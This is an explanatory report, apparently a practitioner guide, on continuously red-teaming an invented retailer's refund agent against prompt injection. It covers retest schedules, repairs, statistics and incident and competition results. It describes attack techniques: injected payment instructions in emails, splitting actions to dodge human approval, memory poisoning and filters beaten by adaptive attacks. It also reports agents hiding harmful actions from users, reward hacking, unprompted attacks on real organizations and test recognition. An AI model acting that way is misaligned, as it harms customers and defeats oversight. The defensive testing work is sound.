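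Requests that the agent passes to staff need a separate count. When an employee receives an honest request for a $50 refund, the customer may still get the money that day, so the handoff shouldn't count as a refusal. But if the vendor's fix makes the agent send half of all small refund requests to staff, the retailer will be paying people to do work it bought the agent to do.

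## Repeating the tests and fixing what they find

The hypothetical retailer's first round of library tests produced 15 confirmed successful attacks, including nine refunds to the wrong account. The retailer needs to fix these failures and keep testing, because the agent will keep changing. Repeating every test after each small edit would take too long, so the retailer divides the work into three layers.

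### A schedule with three layers

| Layer | When it runs | What it includes in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Short suite | After every change, before customers get the new version | 20 attacks run ten times each, direct checks of the payment rules, and 20 honest requests |
| Wider test | Every three months, and after a change of model | The 1,500 library attempts, the adaptive attacker, and two human testers for five days |
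| Targeted test | Within days of an incident or a newly published attack | About 100 variations on that attack |

The short suite is mostly regression tests, which are past failures that the team reruns on later versions. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small, frozen set of cases that covers core workflows and earlier failures.

Ten runs will almost certainly reveal an attack that works half the time, but they have about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of missing one that works 5% of the time. The short suite therefore catches old failures that recur often, while the wider test is meant to find weaker or unfamiliar ones. The wider test also needs new material each time. Giskard's *Continuous AI Red Teaming*, documentation from a testing company, lists news events and changes in a company's own content among the reasons a test set goes out of date.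 A product recall, for instance, would give fraudsters a believable new reason to demand a refund.

A published attack is worth a targeted test even if it was demonstrated on a different model. In its summary of a red-teaming competition, NIST reports that some families of attacks worked across models and scenarios. Attacks that succeeded against the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones.

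A first check can be quick. D'Angelo (2025), a co-founder of Promptfoo, describes starting a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 within half an hour of its release and finding a critical failure minutes later. He calls it an early assessment, mostly of harmful content, and doesn't claim it replaces a full review.

### Changes that should trigger a retest

AIUC also defines a change as material if it could reasonably alter the system's risk, the effectiveness of a control or the approved operating envelope. The table lists the company's ten groups of changes, with invented examples and suggested tests for the refund agent.

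| What changes | Example | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| Model, provider, fine-tuning or safety settings | The vendor switches to a newer model | Everything in the wider test |
| Instructions, retrieval sources or guardrails | The vendor rewrites the refund policy | The short suite |
| Data or its sensitivity | Order records now include phone numbers | Customer-data goals |
| Tools or outside communication | The agent can now change delivery addresses | New goals for that tool |
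| Permissions or approval thresholds | The refund limit rises from $200 to $500 | Payment and approval goals |
| Memory, autonomy or delegation | The agent keeps notes for a year | Memory goals |
| Monitoring, recovery or human oversight | The retailer replaces its alarm system | A detection drill |
| Hosting, supply chain or critical supplier | The retailer changes payment companies | Direct checks of the payment rules |
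| Scale, location, customers or use | The retailer starts selling in France | The library, translated into French |
| Threats, incidents, performance or newly found capabilities | A researcher publishes a new injection | Variations on that injection |

AIUC prefers a targeted reassessment when the company can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. This is feasible for a new alarm system but difficult for a new model, which could respond differently to every attack in the library. Raising the refund limit also takes the agent outside its approved operating envelope, so under AIUC's proposal the retailer would have to reconsider its approval before allowing the larger refunds.

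### When the provider changes the model without notice

The vendor can start a retest only when it knows something has changed. It can ask the provider for a specific model version, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) points out that users have no guarantee the model behind the API stays the same. Providers may modify it to improve safety or cut costs, often without telling anyone.

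Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 connections to models from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They sent the letter "x", asked for one token, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers looked for large shifts in the averages.

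The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 connections, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. They found none on OpenAI's 19 connections. No provider confirmed any of the suspected changes. Two providers did not reply to the researchers, and two others declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

The method costs about $0.14 a year per connection at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives that use longer answers. However, Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the working connections they tried on OpenRouter, a large gateway to models, returned the probabilities the method requires. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method that uses ordinary output instead and costs about a thirtieth as much as its alternatives.

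An alarm from either method might only mean that the provider changed its hardware, so the vendor would still have to run the short suite to find out whether the agent had become easier to trick. The retailer usually can't reach the model directly, so it has to rely on the vendor for this check. As a fallback, the retailer can run the short suite every week, whether or not anyone has announced a change.

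### Following one failure to closure

The red team starts by reproducing the wrong-account refund. Two emails in the library caused all nine successes, so the team sends both again and saves the full input, the model version, the tool calls and the payment records. It also sends the complaint from each email without the injected instruction. If the agent still pays the wrong account, the cause is an ordinary fault rather than prompt injection.

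Next, the team rates the severity of the failure. Any customer can send these emails, they work almost every time, and no daily limit caps the losses. Microsoft's severity scale for conventional server flaws assigns a level below the highest when existing protections can help prevent the worst outcome. The refund agent has no such protection, so this failure gets the retailer's highest rating.

The retailer contains the problem that same afternoon by routing every refund request to staff. It also searches past refunds for any sent to accounts that did not pay for the order, because a real attacker may have found the weakness first.

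The vendor changes the payment tool so that it can pay only the account used for the purchase. The team confirms that the two original emails no longer work, then retests with variants that use different stories and languages, or place the instruction in a delivery note or a photo.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* describes a similar repair. The founder of Microsoft's AI red team said the company's incident responders generated 100 variants of one reported vulnerability, applied defenses and tested them again. He said this reduced weeks of expert work to hours. The article doesn't report how many variants still worked after the repair.

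An engineer also sends a request directly to the payment tool to pay a mismatched account. The 50 honest requests might reveal a side effect, such as customers now needing help from staff if they have closed the card used for the order.

Finally, the two emails, several variants and the direct check become regression tests. AIUC also proposes that the report record the acceptance criteria, the retest, the remaining risk and any conditions on approval. The company using the agent would decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so the retailer would close the refund agent's case even though the vendor made the repair.

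### Which repairs hold up against new wording

The vendor and the retailer could have chosen a different repair:

| Repair | In the refund agent | Protection against new wording | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a permission | The tool can pay only the original account | Strong, if the code has no gaps | Staff handle customers with closed accounts |
| Add an approval | Staff approve every refund | Depends on staff checking the records themselves | Staff time and slower refunds |
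| Filter input | A program screens incoming email | Often weak | Some honest emails never reach the agent |
| Retrain the model | The developer trains it to resist similar attacks | Better against familiar attacks than new ones | A new model version to retest |

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses with a program that revised each injection over six rounds, using only each version's success rate as feedback. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, the PIGuard filter stopped every standard attack, but the revised attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Against another filter, DataFilter, the success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), DataFilter's developers had reported a rate below 1% against attacks they wrote specifically to fool it. The two papers used different tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but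 a developer's own attempts to break a filter are not enough.

Defenses that limit the agent's actions did better. The revised attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use for a given request. Progent lowered agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks by at most 7 percentage points. CaMeL, which tracks where data came from and where it may go, was the most effective defense overall, but it lowered that rate the most on four of the five models.

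These results may somewhat overstate how well the action limits work. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that such controls have been tested against adaptive attacks much less than filters have. GPT-4o-mini is also an old model, and on Claude Haiku 4.5 the standard attack worked only 0.3% of the time even without a defense.

Attacks on refund agents are particularly hard to filter. In Ma and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded against the PIGuard filter 54.2% of the time when the user let outside content decide what the agent should do, compared with 17.3% when the user's request specified everything. A refund agent is closer to the first case, because it learns what the customer wants from the customer's email. An attacker can write the new account number as an ordinary detail of the complaint, so the filter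 has no obvious command to detect.

Retraining can make attacks succeed less often, as OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6 showed, but it doesn't guarantee that a new one will fail. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that injections written by groups of attacking agents that shared notes still worked on frontier models. For the wrong-account refund, the retailer should require the payment rule and treat filtering or retraining as extra protection.

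Staff approval is more useful for the cases a fixed rule can't decide. But the agent could give staff a false summary, so the approval screen should take the order and account details directly from the retailer's records.

### Turning findings into automated tests

Microsoft released RAMPART in May 2026 to help developers keep red-team findings as tests. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* explains that developers write the tests in pytest, a common Python testing tool, and can run them automatically on every code change. RAMPART uses PyRIT for its attacks, and developers write an adapter to connect RAMPART to their agent.

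A test for the wrong-account refund would plant the malicious email, ask the agent to process the inbox, and check what happened. According to Microsoft's *Overview*, RAMPART can check for a tool call, particular text in the reply, or a side effect such as a completed payment. After the repair, the agent might still request the bad payment and have it refused. The vendor should therefore check for both the request and the payment, blocking the release if the payment goes through and recording a refused request as a near miss.

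RAMPART also has tests for good behavior, called probes. The vendor can use one to check that an honest customer still gets a refund.

To handle results that vary, RAMPART can run a test several times in fresh sessions. Microsoft's announcement gives the example of requiring an action to be safe in at least 80% of runs, which suggests that two successful attacks in ten would be acceptable. But Microsoft's *pytest Integration* states that any unsafe run fails the whole group, and the source code in Microsoft's *API Reference* confirms this. With ten runs and an 80% threshold:

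| Results | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 10 safe | Pass |
| 8 safe, 2 errors | Pass |
| 9 safe, 1 successful attack | Fail |
| 7 safe, 3 errors | Fail |

The strict rule, which allows no unsafe runs, makes sense for retesting a failure that the vendor claims to have fixed. It would be a poor release rule for the full library, because an agent that attacks truly succeed against 1% of the time would almost never get through 1,500 attempts without an unsafe run.

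RAMPART is still at an early stage. Microsoft's *RAMPART* page on the Python Package Index lists only version 0.1.0, and the documentation lists one built-in attack type, indirect prompt injection. A team would have to write its own tests for other attacks.

ASAPP's *Beyond alignment* (2026) describes a similar process for the company's customer-service agents. ASAPP uses Promptfoo's attacking agents to run thousands of tests, including attempts to make an agent promise something it has no authority to offer. When someone finds a new risky prompt, ASAPP turns it into a template to test the whole category of attack, which is a sensible way to avoid fixing only the original wording.

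The rest of ASAPP's account is harder to assess. The company says its success rate gives a "deterministic view" of security and that automated graders remove human bias, but success rates vary by chance and graders make mistakes too. ASAPP (2026) says in its press release that customers need specific metrics and regular reports, but neither document includes measurements or explains how the system fixes weaknesses automatically.

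### How many attempts a comparison needs

Suppose the refund agent's average success rate was 1% and the retailer wants to notice if a new version raises it to 3%. It accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. This second figure is the test's power. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the number of attempts needed for each version is approximately:

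n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The two numbers in the first bracket correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. With rates of 1% and 3%, n is about 765 attempts per version. Smaller rises require many more:

| Rise to detect | Attempts per version | Attempts to check each of 30 goals separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | About 2,315 | About 69,450 |
| 1% to 3% | About 765 | About 22,950 |
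| 1% to 5% | About 280 | About 8,400 |

The retailer's 1,500 library attempts look like enough to detect a rise in the average from 1% to 3%, but the formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If all five runs of each email always had the same result, the 1,500 attempts would count as only 300. The library could then reliably detect a rise to 5%, but not to 3%.

Human review can cost more than computing. If each attempt costs $0.20, the judge flags 3% of attempts, and a reviewer needs five minutes per flag, running the full library costs $300 and requires nearly four hours of review. Testing every goal with 765 attempts costs about $4,600 and requires about 57 hours of review, which is too much for every release. Using 765 attempts only for the four high-priority goals in the retailer's sample of eight would cost about $610 and require about eight hours of review, which is manageable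 every three months.

If the retailer adds a $1,000 daily cap on refunds the agent can pay without approval, a weakness that appears just after a quarterly test could cost about $90,000 before the next one, assuming nobody notices the losses. Monthly tests would reduce that to about $30,000, so the retailer could reasonably test the payment goals every month and the rest every quarter.

Small samples also cause false alarms. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) recommends blocking a release when success rates for the most important kinds of attack rise by 3 percentage points. If the retailer applied that threshold to goals with 50 attempts each, two successes would raise a goal's success rate from zero to 4%, enough to block the release. A goal with a true rate of 1% would produce at least two successes about 9% of the time. With 30 such goals, at least one would do so about 94% of the time.

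One solution is to allow a third verdict, "inconclusive". *AgentAssay* (2026) fails a new version only if the difference is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. It passes a version only if the test found no significant difference and had enough power to detect one. All other cases are inconclusive. With 50 attempts per goal, many of the retailer's comparisons would be inconclusive, so the team could run more attempts on just those goals.

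The team can also compare groups of related attacks. The retailer, for example, might group all the emails about broken items. *CASPER* (2026) discusses this approach as a compromise between judging single cases, which vary too much, and relying on an overall average. If an attack is confirmed to have achieved a high-priority goal, the team still needs to fix the weakness, whatever the comparison shows.

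### Measuring detection and repair

The retailer needs three measures of how well the process works over time:

- **Time to detect** runs from the release that introduced a weakness to the day someone confirms it.
- **Time to repair** runs from that confirmation to a successful retest of the repaired live agent.
- **Recurrence** is the share of closed failures that work again in a later version.

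Suppose the invented agent went live with the wrong-account weakness, the red team confirmed it 40 days later, and the repaired version passed its retest 14 days after that. The time to detect is 40 days and the time to repair is 14 days. If a weakness first appeared after launch, the vendor can find out when by rerunning the attack on saved older versions.

The retailer should record time to containment separately from time to repair, because sending refund requests to staff on the first afternoon stopped the losses long before the repair was ready. The retailer should also list the age of every open case, because an average repair time leaves out cases that are still unfixed.

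The recurrence rate should count reworded attacks that exploit the same weakness. Otherwise the vendor could treat each reworded email as a different problem and report that no old failure had returned. If one of four closed failures returns after a model update, the recurrence rate is 25%, but with so few cases, naming the failure is more useful than giving the percentage.

### Testing whether the security team notices

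A detection drill measures how quickly staff notice an attack on the live agent. For the drill, the retailer can use the wrong-account refund, with its marked accounts and the same payment and permission limits as in its other live tests. One person outside the monitoring team holds the list of test orders and can stop the drill. The security and finance staff on duty don't know when the drill will happen.

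The red team might send ten malicious emails within an hour, then on another day attempt a single $150 refund that looks more like ordinary business. For each drill, the team records when the attack began, when an alert appeared, when a person read it, and when that person stopped the agent. These times can show whether a delay came from the alert system or from the staff. If the new payment rule blocks the refunds, the team can still test whether repeated refusals trigger an alert.

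AIUC recommends testing whether staff can pause or restrict an agent. The employee in the drill should therefore use the real switch, after the retailer has arranged for people to handle customers while the agent is off. The red team then sends a harmless test request to confirm that the agent has stopped and checks that no payments are still waiting in a queue.

If nobody notices within 24 hours, the controller ends the drill and records "not detected within 24 hours." Leaving that result out of the average detection time would make the security team look faster than it is.

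## What the testing has caught and what it has missed

The strongest evidence about agents in real use comes from Microsoft, whose red team attacked deployed systems for twelve months and described the results in June 2026. The agents had their tools, memory and approval steps in place, while competitions and benchmarks mostly use simulated ones. However, Microsoft doesn't say whose systems it tested, and it uses phrases like "very high frequency" instead of giving the rates a buyer would want.

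### A year of attacks on deployed agents

The red team defeated human approval more consistently than any other control. This is the step where an agent stops and asks a person before it does something serious. Sometimes the testers wore the approvers down with repeated requests, and sometimes they exploited the agent's failure to always ask when it should have. They also split harmful actions into small steps, none of which clearly needed a review.

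The hypothetical refund agent could fail in the same ways. If the model decides which cases go to staff, an attacker can email it an argument that a $600 refund is routine. If the payment system decides by amount, an attacker can ask for three $200 refunds on one order. The retailer gave the goal "more than $200 without approval" a medium priority, and Microsoft's finding is a good reason to raise that priority.

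Microsoft recommends that a fixed rule trigger the approval request, that approvers see each part of a compound action separately, and that companies watch for unusual patterns of requests. For the refund agent, the fixed rule would have to add up all the refunds on an order, because a rule that checked each payment alone would let the three $200 refunds through.

Prompt injection through outside content remained the most reliable way to compromise an agent. The red team often combined it with memory poisoning, in which the injected text plants an instruction in the agent's long-term memory. After one successful injection, the agent carries the instruction into later sessions. The attack success rate counts this as one success, even if the instruction goes on to affect a thousand refunds.

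Session context contamination and other gradual attacks also worked well. Detecting them requires analyzing the agent's behavior across the whole session, which most of the systems could not do.

Many of the most damaging attacks depended on first getting the agent to reveal details of its tools or design. This supports the invented retailer's decision to give its testers that information from the start.

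### Failures in named products

One of the best-known public cases is a flaw that researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an attacker could extract any data in the assistant's context by sending one email, without the victim clicking on anything. Aim told Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May, and Aim published it in June under the name EchoLeak.

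EchoLeak had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything, as SecurityWeek notes.

Noma Security found a similar flaw, ForcedLeak, in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives it a severity score of 9.4 and says attackers could have used indirect prompt injection to steal customer records. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* dates Noma's report to July 28, 2025, and Salesforce's fix to September 8, 42 days later.

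Salesforce regained control of an expired web domain that its software still trusted. It also told Hackread (*ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*) that its patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Neither repair prevents an agent from following an injected instruction, but both limit what the agent can do if it follows one, as the payment rule does for the refund agent.

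The head of Aim's research team described ForcedLeak, the Salesforce flaw, as a variant of EchoLeak (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). EchoLeak had been public for almost seven weeks when Noma reported ForcedLeak to Salesforce. A targeted test soon after the EchoLeak announcement, like those in the retailer's schedule, might have found ForcedLeak first, though this is easier to say in hindsight.

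Copilot had another data-theft flaw a year after EchoLeak. The Next Web describes SearchLeak, which Varonis Threat Labs found in Copilot's enterprise search and which put emails, calendar entries and files at risk. Microsoft rated it critical in June 2026. The attack combined three bugs and needed the victim to click a link, so it seems to have been a new weakness rather than a return of EchoLeak.

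In *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the security startup CodeWall says that its automated attacker got into the live database of Lilli, the consulting firm's internal AI assistant, within two hours on February 28, 2026. The breach didn't involve prompt injection. The database held 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. CodeWall notified McKinsey on March 1. By the next day, McKinsey had closed the unprotected connections, taken a development environment offline and blocked public access to the technical documentation.

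McKinsey told The Stack that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorized party had accessed client data. Both companies' accounts can be true if CodeWall's program could reach far more data than it opened. CodeWall says it limited its access to what it needed to confirm the flaws.

The attacker used SQL injection, an old database attack that programmers know how to prevent. But the database also held Lilli's instructions, in 95 configurations that an intruder could have rewritten. The equivalent for the refund agent would be an intruder editing the refund policy in the vendor's database. A red team that only sent the agent malicious emails would never find this weakness.

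CodeWall's founder told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration tests had missed the flaw for more than two years. He sells continuous testing, so he has an interest in that comparison. One successful attack is also weak evidence of how well his product works unless we know how many other targets it failed to break.

### The 2026 indirect-injection competition

A buyer can't tell from individual cases how often attacks succeed. Dziemian and colleagues provide much more data on this from a three-week public competition, in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios for a share of $40,000 in prizes. The agents used business tools in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15 and operated a computer through its screen in 8.

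In each scenario, the participant wrote one piece of outside content, such as part of an email or a code comment, which the agent encountered during an ordinary task. For example, a user might ask an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attack would have to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary.

In most of the competition's 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and did not mention it in its final reply to the user. Seven scenarios checked only the action. The organizers required concealment in the others because people tend to read only the reply, and a hidden attack can continue doing damage.

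The final results cover 37 scenarios and exclude four from a trial round. Participants broke every model, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count all attempts, not just those submitted for judging. Attacks succeeded most often against agents with business tools (4.8%), followed by agents operating a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

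For a refund agent, these rates are probably too low, because stolen money is gone whether or not the agent mentions the payment. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but it hid the attack in its reply in only about half of those. Opus 4.5 hid the attack in 24% of the cases where it took the action, so its rate for harmful actions alone was about 2%, four times its published score.

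Other conditions favored the attackers. They saw the whole conversation before writing anything, and they knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. A real fraudster would have to discover or guess much of this. The organizers also asked vendors to switch off the guardrails that some normally run in front of their models.

Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, which seems too strong. The rates average over everyone who took part, including people with little experience, and a few participants were much better than the rest. The organizers identified five groups of reusable attack templates, and in four of them a single person wrote every attack. A real attacker with that much skill could do better than average. Real attackers can also send follow-up messages, which the competition didn't allow.

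Each attack also got only one judged run per model, and many didn't work when the organizers repeated them on the same model.

#### Attacks that work on several models

After the competition, the organizers reran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which presented the task as a simulation, needed only small changes to succeed in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

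A retailer building a fixed library should therefore look for attacks that have beaten the strongest models. Ten such attacks would probably test the refund agent better than a hundred that worked only on weak models.

The same set of attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But across all the models tested, those with higher scores on a difficult science test weren't reliably harder to attack. The correlation was weak (−0.31) and could easily have been due to chance, so a vendor can't assume that a more capable model is more secure.

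#### The earlier competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the larger 2025 competition, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models across 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every forbidden behavior. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%, which helped establish that content an agent reads can be more dangerous than what a user types.

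Agents haven't necessarily improved by as much as the difference between those percentages and the 2026 results, because the models and scenarios changed and the 2026 rules added the concealment requirement. The 2025 study also divided successes by user sessions rather than by attempts. Its 62,000 successes were about 3.4% of all 1.8 million attempts.

### Results for newer models

Developers now publish some attack results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's cards are especially useful because they separate the results by setting and number of attempts. The figures below for Opus 4.6 and for Opus 4.8 in coding come from VentureBeat. The figures for the benchmark by Gray Swan, the company that ran both competitions, come from Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

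| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, no safeguards | 1 | 7.03% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
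| Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

The first two rows show how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. In about a fifth of the cases, all 200 attempts failed, presumably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others.

A newer model can also score worse because the test was harder. Opus 4.6 had a 0% failure rate in coding, even after 200 attempts, while Opus 4.8 failed 7.03% of the time on a single attempt. Anthropic used an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan for the later test, so the higher rate may reflect a stronger attack rather than a weaker model.

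Professional red-teamers attacked Opus 4.8 as a browser agent in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training, and they hijacked it about 31% of the time before safeguards were applied. For Opus 5, released in July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 scenarios. But the article describes this as a result for Anthropic's own software, which may include safeguards that weren't applied in the Opus 4.8 result. A vendor that builds a refund agent on the same model wouldn't necessarily get those safeguards.

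Anthropic's card also compares Opus 5 with its competitors. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had reported that Sol failed on only 0.05% of direct injections from GPT-Red, the automated attacker it had trained Sol to resist. Both figures for Sol can be right, because Gray Swan used indirect injections and a different attacker, and allowed more attempts. A buyer who saw only one of them would be misled about Sol's security.

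Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker with results for models from late 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.7%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Differences this large make the choice of model important for an agent that reads email from strangers.

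The tracker is independent in the sense that Gray Swan, by its own account, pays for the public tests and controls the findings. But Gray Swan also supplies testing tools to developers, and it built 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's model still came last on prompt injection, which is some evidence against favoritism.

A low score may also reflect the limits of the attacks. Wallace and colleagues wrote in July that OpenAI's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so those tests could no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. The security vendor PromptArmor describes its own benchmark of longer business tasks in *FrontierBreach* and claims that no other known benchmark had beaten Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's tracker gives Carbon a 2.5% failure rate, so that claim is at best out of date.

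OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Sol, still seems to have more trouble with indirect injections than direct ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says OpenAI reported that the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. If that is accurate, about 29 in every 1,000 indirect attacks still worked. The refund agent would face this kind of attack in a customer's email.

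### Gaps in coverage

#### Harm without an attacker

An attack success rate leaves out anything an agent does wrong when nobody is attacking it. Gray Swan's tracker includes one such failure, reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. Reward hacking rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, in 25 scenarios, to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In a more serious example, models attacked real organizations during hacking tests in 2026, though no outsider had injected instructions to do so.

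Suppose the refund agent's vendor judges it by how many complaints it closes. The agent could learn that paying is the quickest way to close one, and start refunding orders that were never late. Each refund would go to the right customer and be under $200, and the refunds would not change the result of any attack in the library. The retailer could catch this by checking a random sample of ordinary refunds against the delivery records every month.

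#### Slow failures

Dziemian and colleagues gave each agent a single turn, and Gray Swan's published rates stop at 15 attempts. Tests this short can't detect an agent whose decisions get worse over three months as notes accumulate in its memory. Microsoft's engagements show that planted memories can carry over between sessions and that attacks can build up within a session, but not how often an agent drifts over months without any attack.

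To look for drift, the retailer could leave one staging copy running for a quarter without clearing its memory, then send the same 50 honest requests to that copy and a fresh one. If the older copy approves refunds that the fresh one refuses, something in its memory has probably changed its behavior.

#### Agents that deal with other agents

Two agents can each pass their own tests and still fail when they work together. Microsoft wants tests of the whole system to cover agents that misrepresent their identity or permissions to each other, but it doesn't report how often this happens, so the evidence is weaker than for approval or memory.

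The refund agent doesn't work with other agents yet. If the retailer connected it to a courier's agent that reports lost parcels, a tester would need to compromise the courier's agent and see whether the refund agent issues refunds based only on its reports. Without the courier's permission or a stand-in for its agent, the retailer could test only its own agent.

#### Attacks that nobody has tried yet

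Tests can also miss an attack that nobody has thought of. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent in which none of 720 attempts succeeded. An outside researcher then devised a new attack that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

After 720 failed attacks, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.4%. Even if the ten runs of each of the 72 scenarios always gave the same result, the limit would be only about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test.

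### Models that recognize a test

A model may detect that it is in a test and behave differently, which could bias the results in either direction. The refund agent will seem more secure than it is if it is more cautious about following instructions when an order looks fake, and less secure than it is if it is less careful because no real money seems to be at stake.

The best evidence in the cases so far points to the second kind of error, because the models in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated. It's not clear how far this applies to an agent handling parcel complaints.

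Reading a model's output also won't catch every case in which it recognizes a test, because a model can detect that a customer is called "Test User 7" without mentioning it. The retailer can measure the effect of these clues directly by making two staging copies, one with obviously fake names and one with realistic customers, and sending both the same attack emails. It should count how often each agent requests a bad payment, since the new payment rule blocks the payment itself.

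If the true rates were 18% in one copy and 5% in the other, the retailer would need about 90 independent attempts in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Smaller differences would take many more. Even with enough attempts, the comparison could mislead if the model recognized both copies as tests from a clue the team overlooked. A few attempts on the live agent can help, but ten would reveal only a very large difference.

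### Who finds the failures, and how many incidents testing prevents

The failures above came to light in different ways, and it's worth keeping them apart when judging how well testing works.

| Failure | Who found it | Known harm before the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Resignation email in OpenAI's Atlas | The company's own automated attacker | None, since it happened in a test |
| EchoLeak | Aim Security, an outside company | None, according to Microsoft |
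| ForcedLeak | Noma Security, an outside company | Unclear, and customers had to search old records for signs of an attack |
| Lilli | CodeWall, an outside company | No evidence of access to client data, according to McKinsey |

In other cases, the damage came before detection. The publisher of the postmark-mcp connector had already added the line of code that sent data out, and Anthropic learned from a later review that its test agents had broken into three organizations.

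Outsiders found all three named enterprise failures in the table, but this doesn't mean they find most failures. A security company benefits from publishing a flaw it finds in a famous product, while a vendor that finds the same flaw can fix it without disclosing it. Microsoft's twelve months of engagements may have uncovered dozens of comparable problems that were never named.

The line between testing and outside discovery isn't always clear. DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) explains that CodeWall carried out its attack under McKinsey's disclosure program, which invites outsiders to probe certain systems and report what they find. Anthropic includes a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such reports, among the tests in a system card. A company that runs such a program can reasonably count the results as part of its testing, as long as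 it says who found them.

A company can get a rough idea of how much its testing misses by having two teams work separately and comparing their lists. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If the first team finds n₁ weaknesses, the second finds n₂, and m are on both lists, the estimated total is:

total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose in a later round of tests, the invented retailer's team finds six weaknesses, an outside tester finds five, and three are the same. The estimated total is 6 × 5 ÷ 3, or ten. Together they have found eight, so an estimated two remain. The true number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. Two teams using the same attack library would have very similar lists and could wrongly conclude that they had found almost everything.

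The number of incidents that continuous testing has prevented is harder to estimate. Microsoft's account of its engagements doesn't include a figure, and counting repaired weaknesses wouldn't provide one, because attackers might never have targeted some of them. A proper estimate would compare losses at similar companies with and without continuous testing. Even then, companies that test more probably also have stricter payment rules and better monitoring, so the effect of testing would be hard to isolate.

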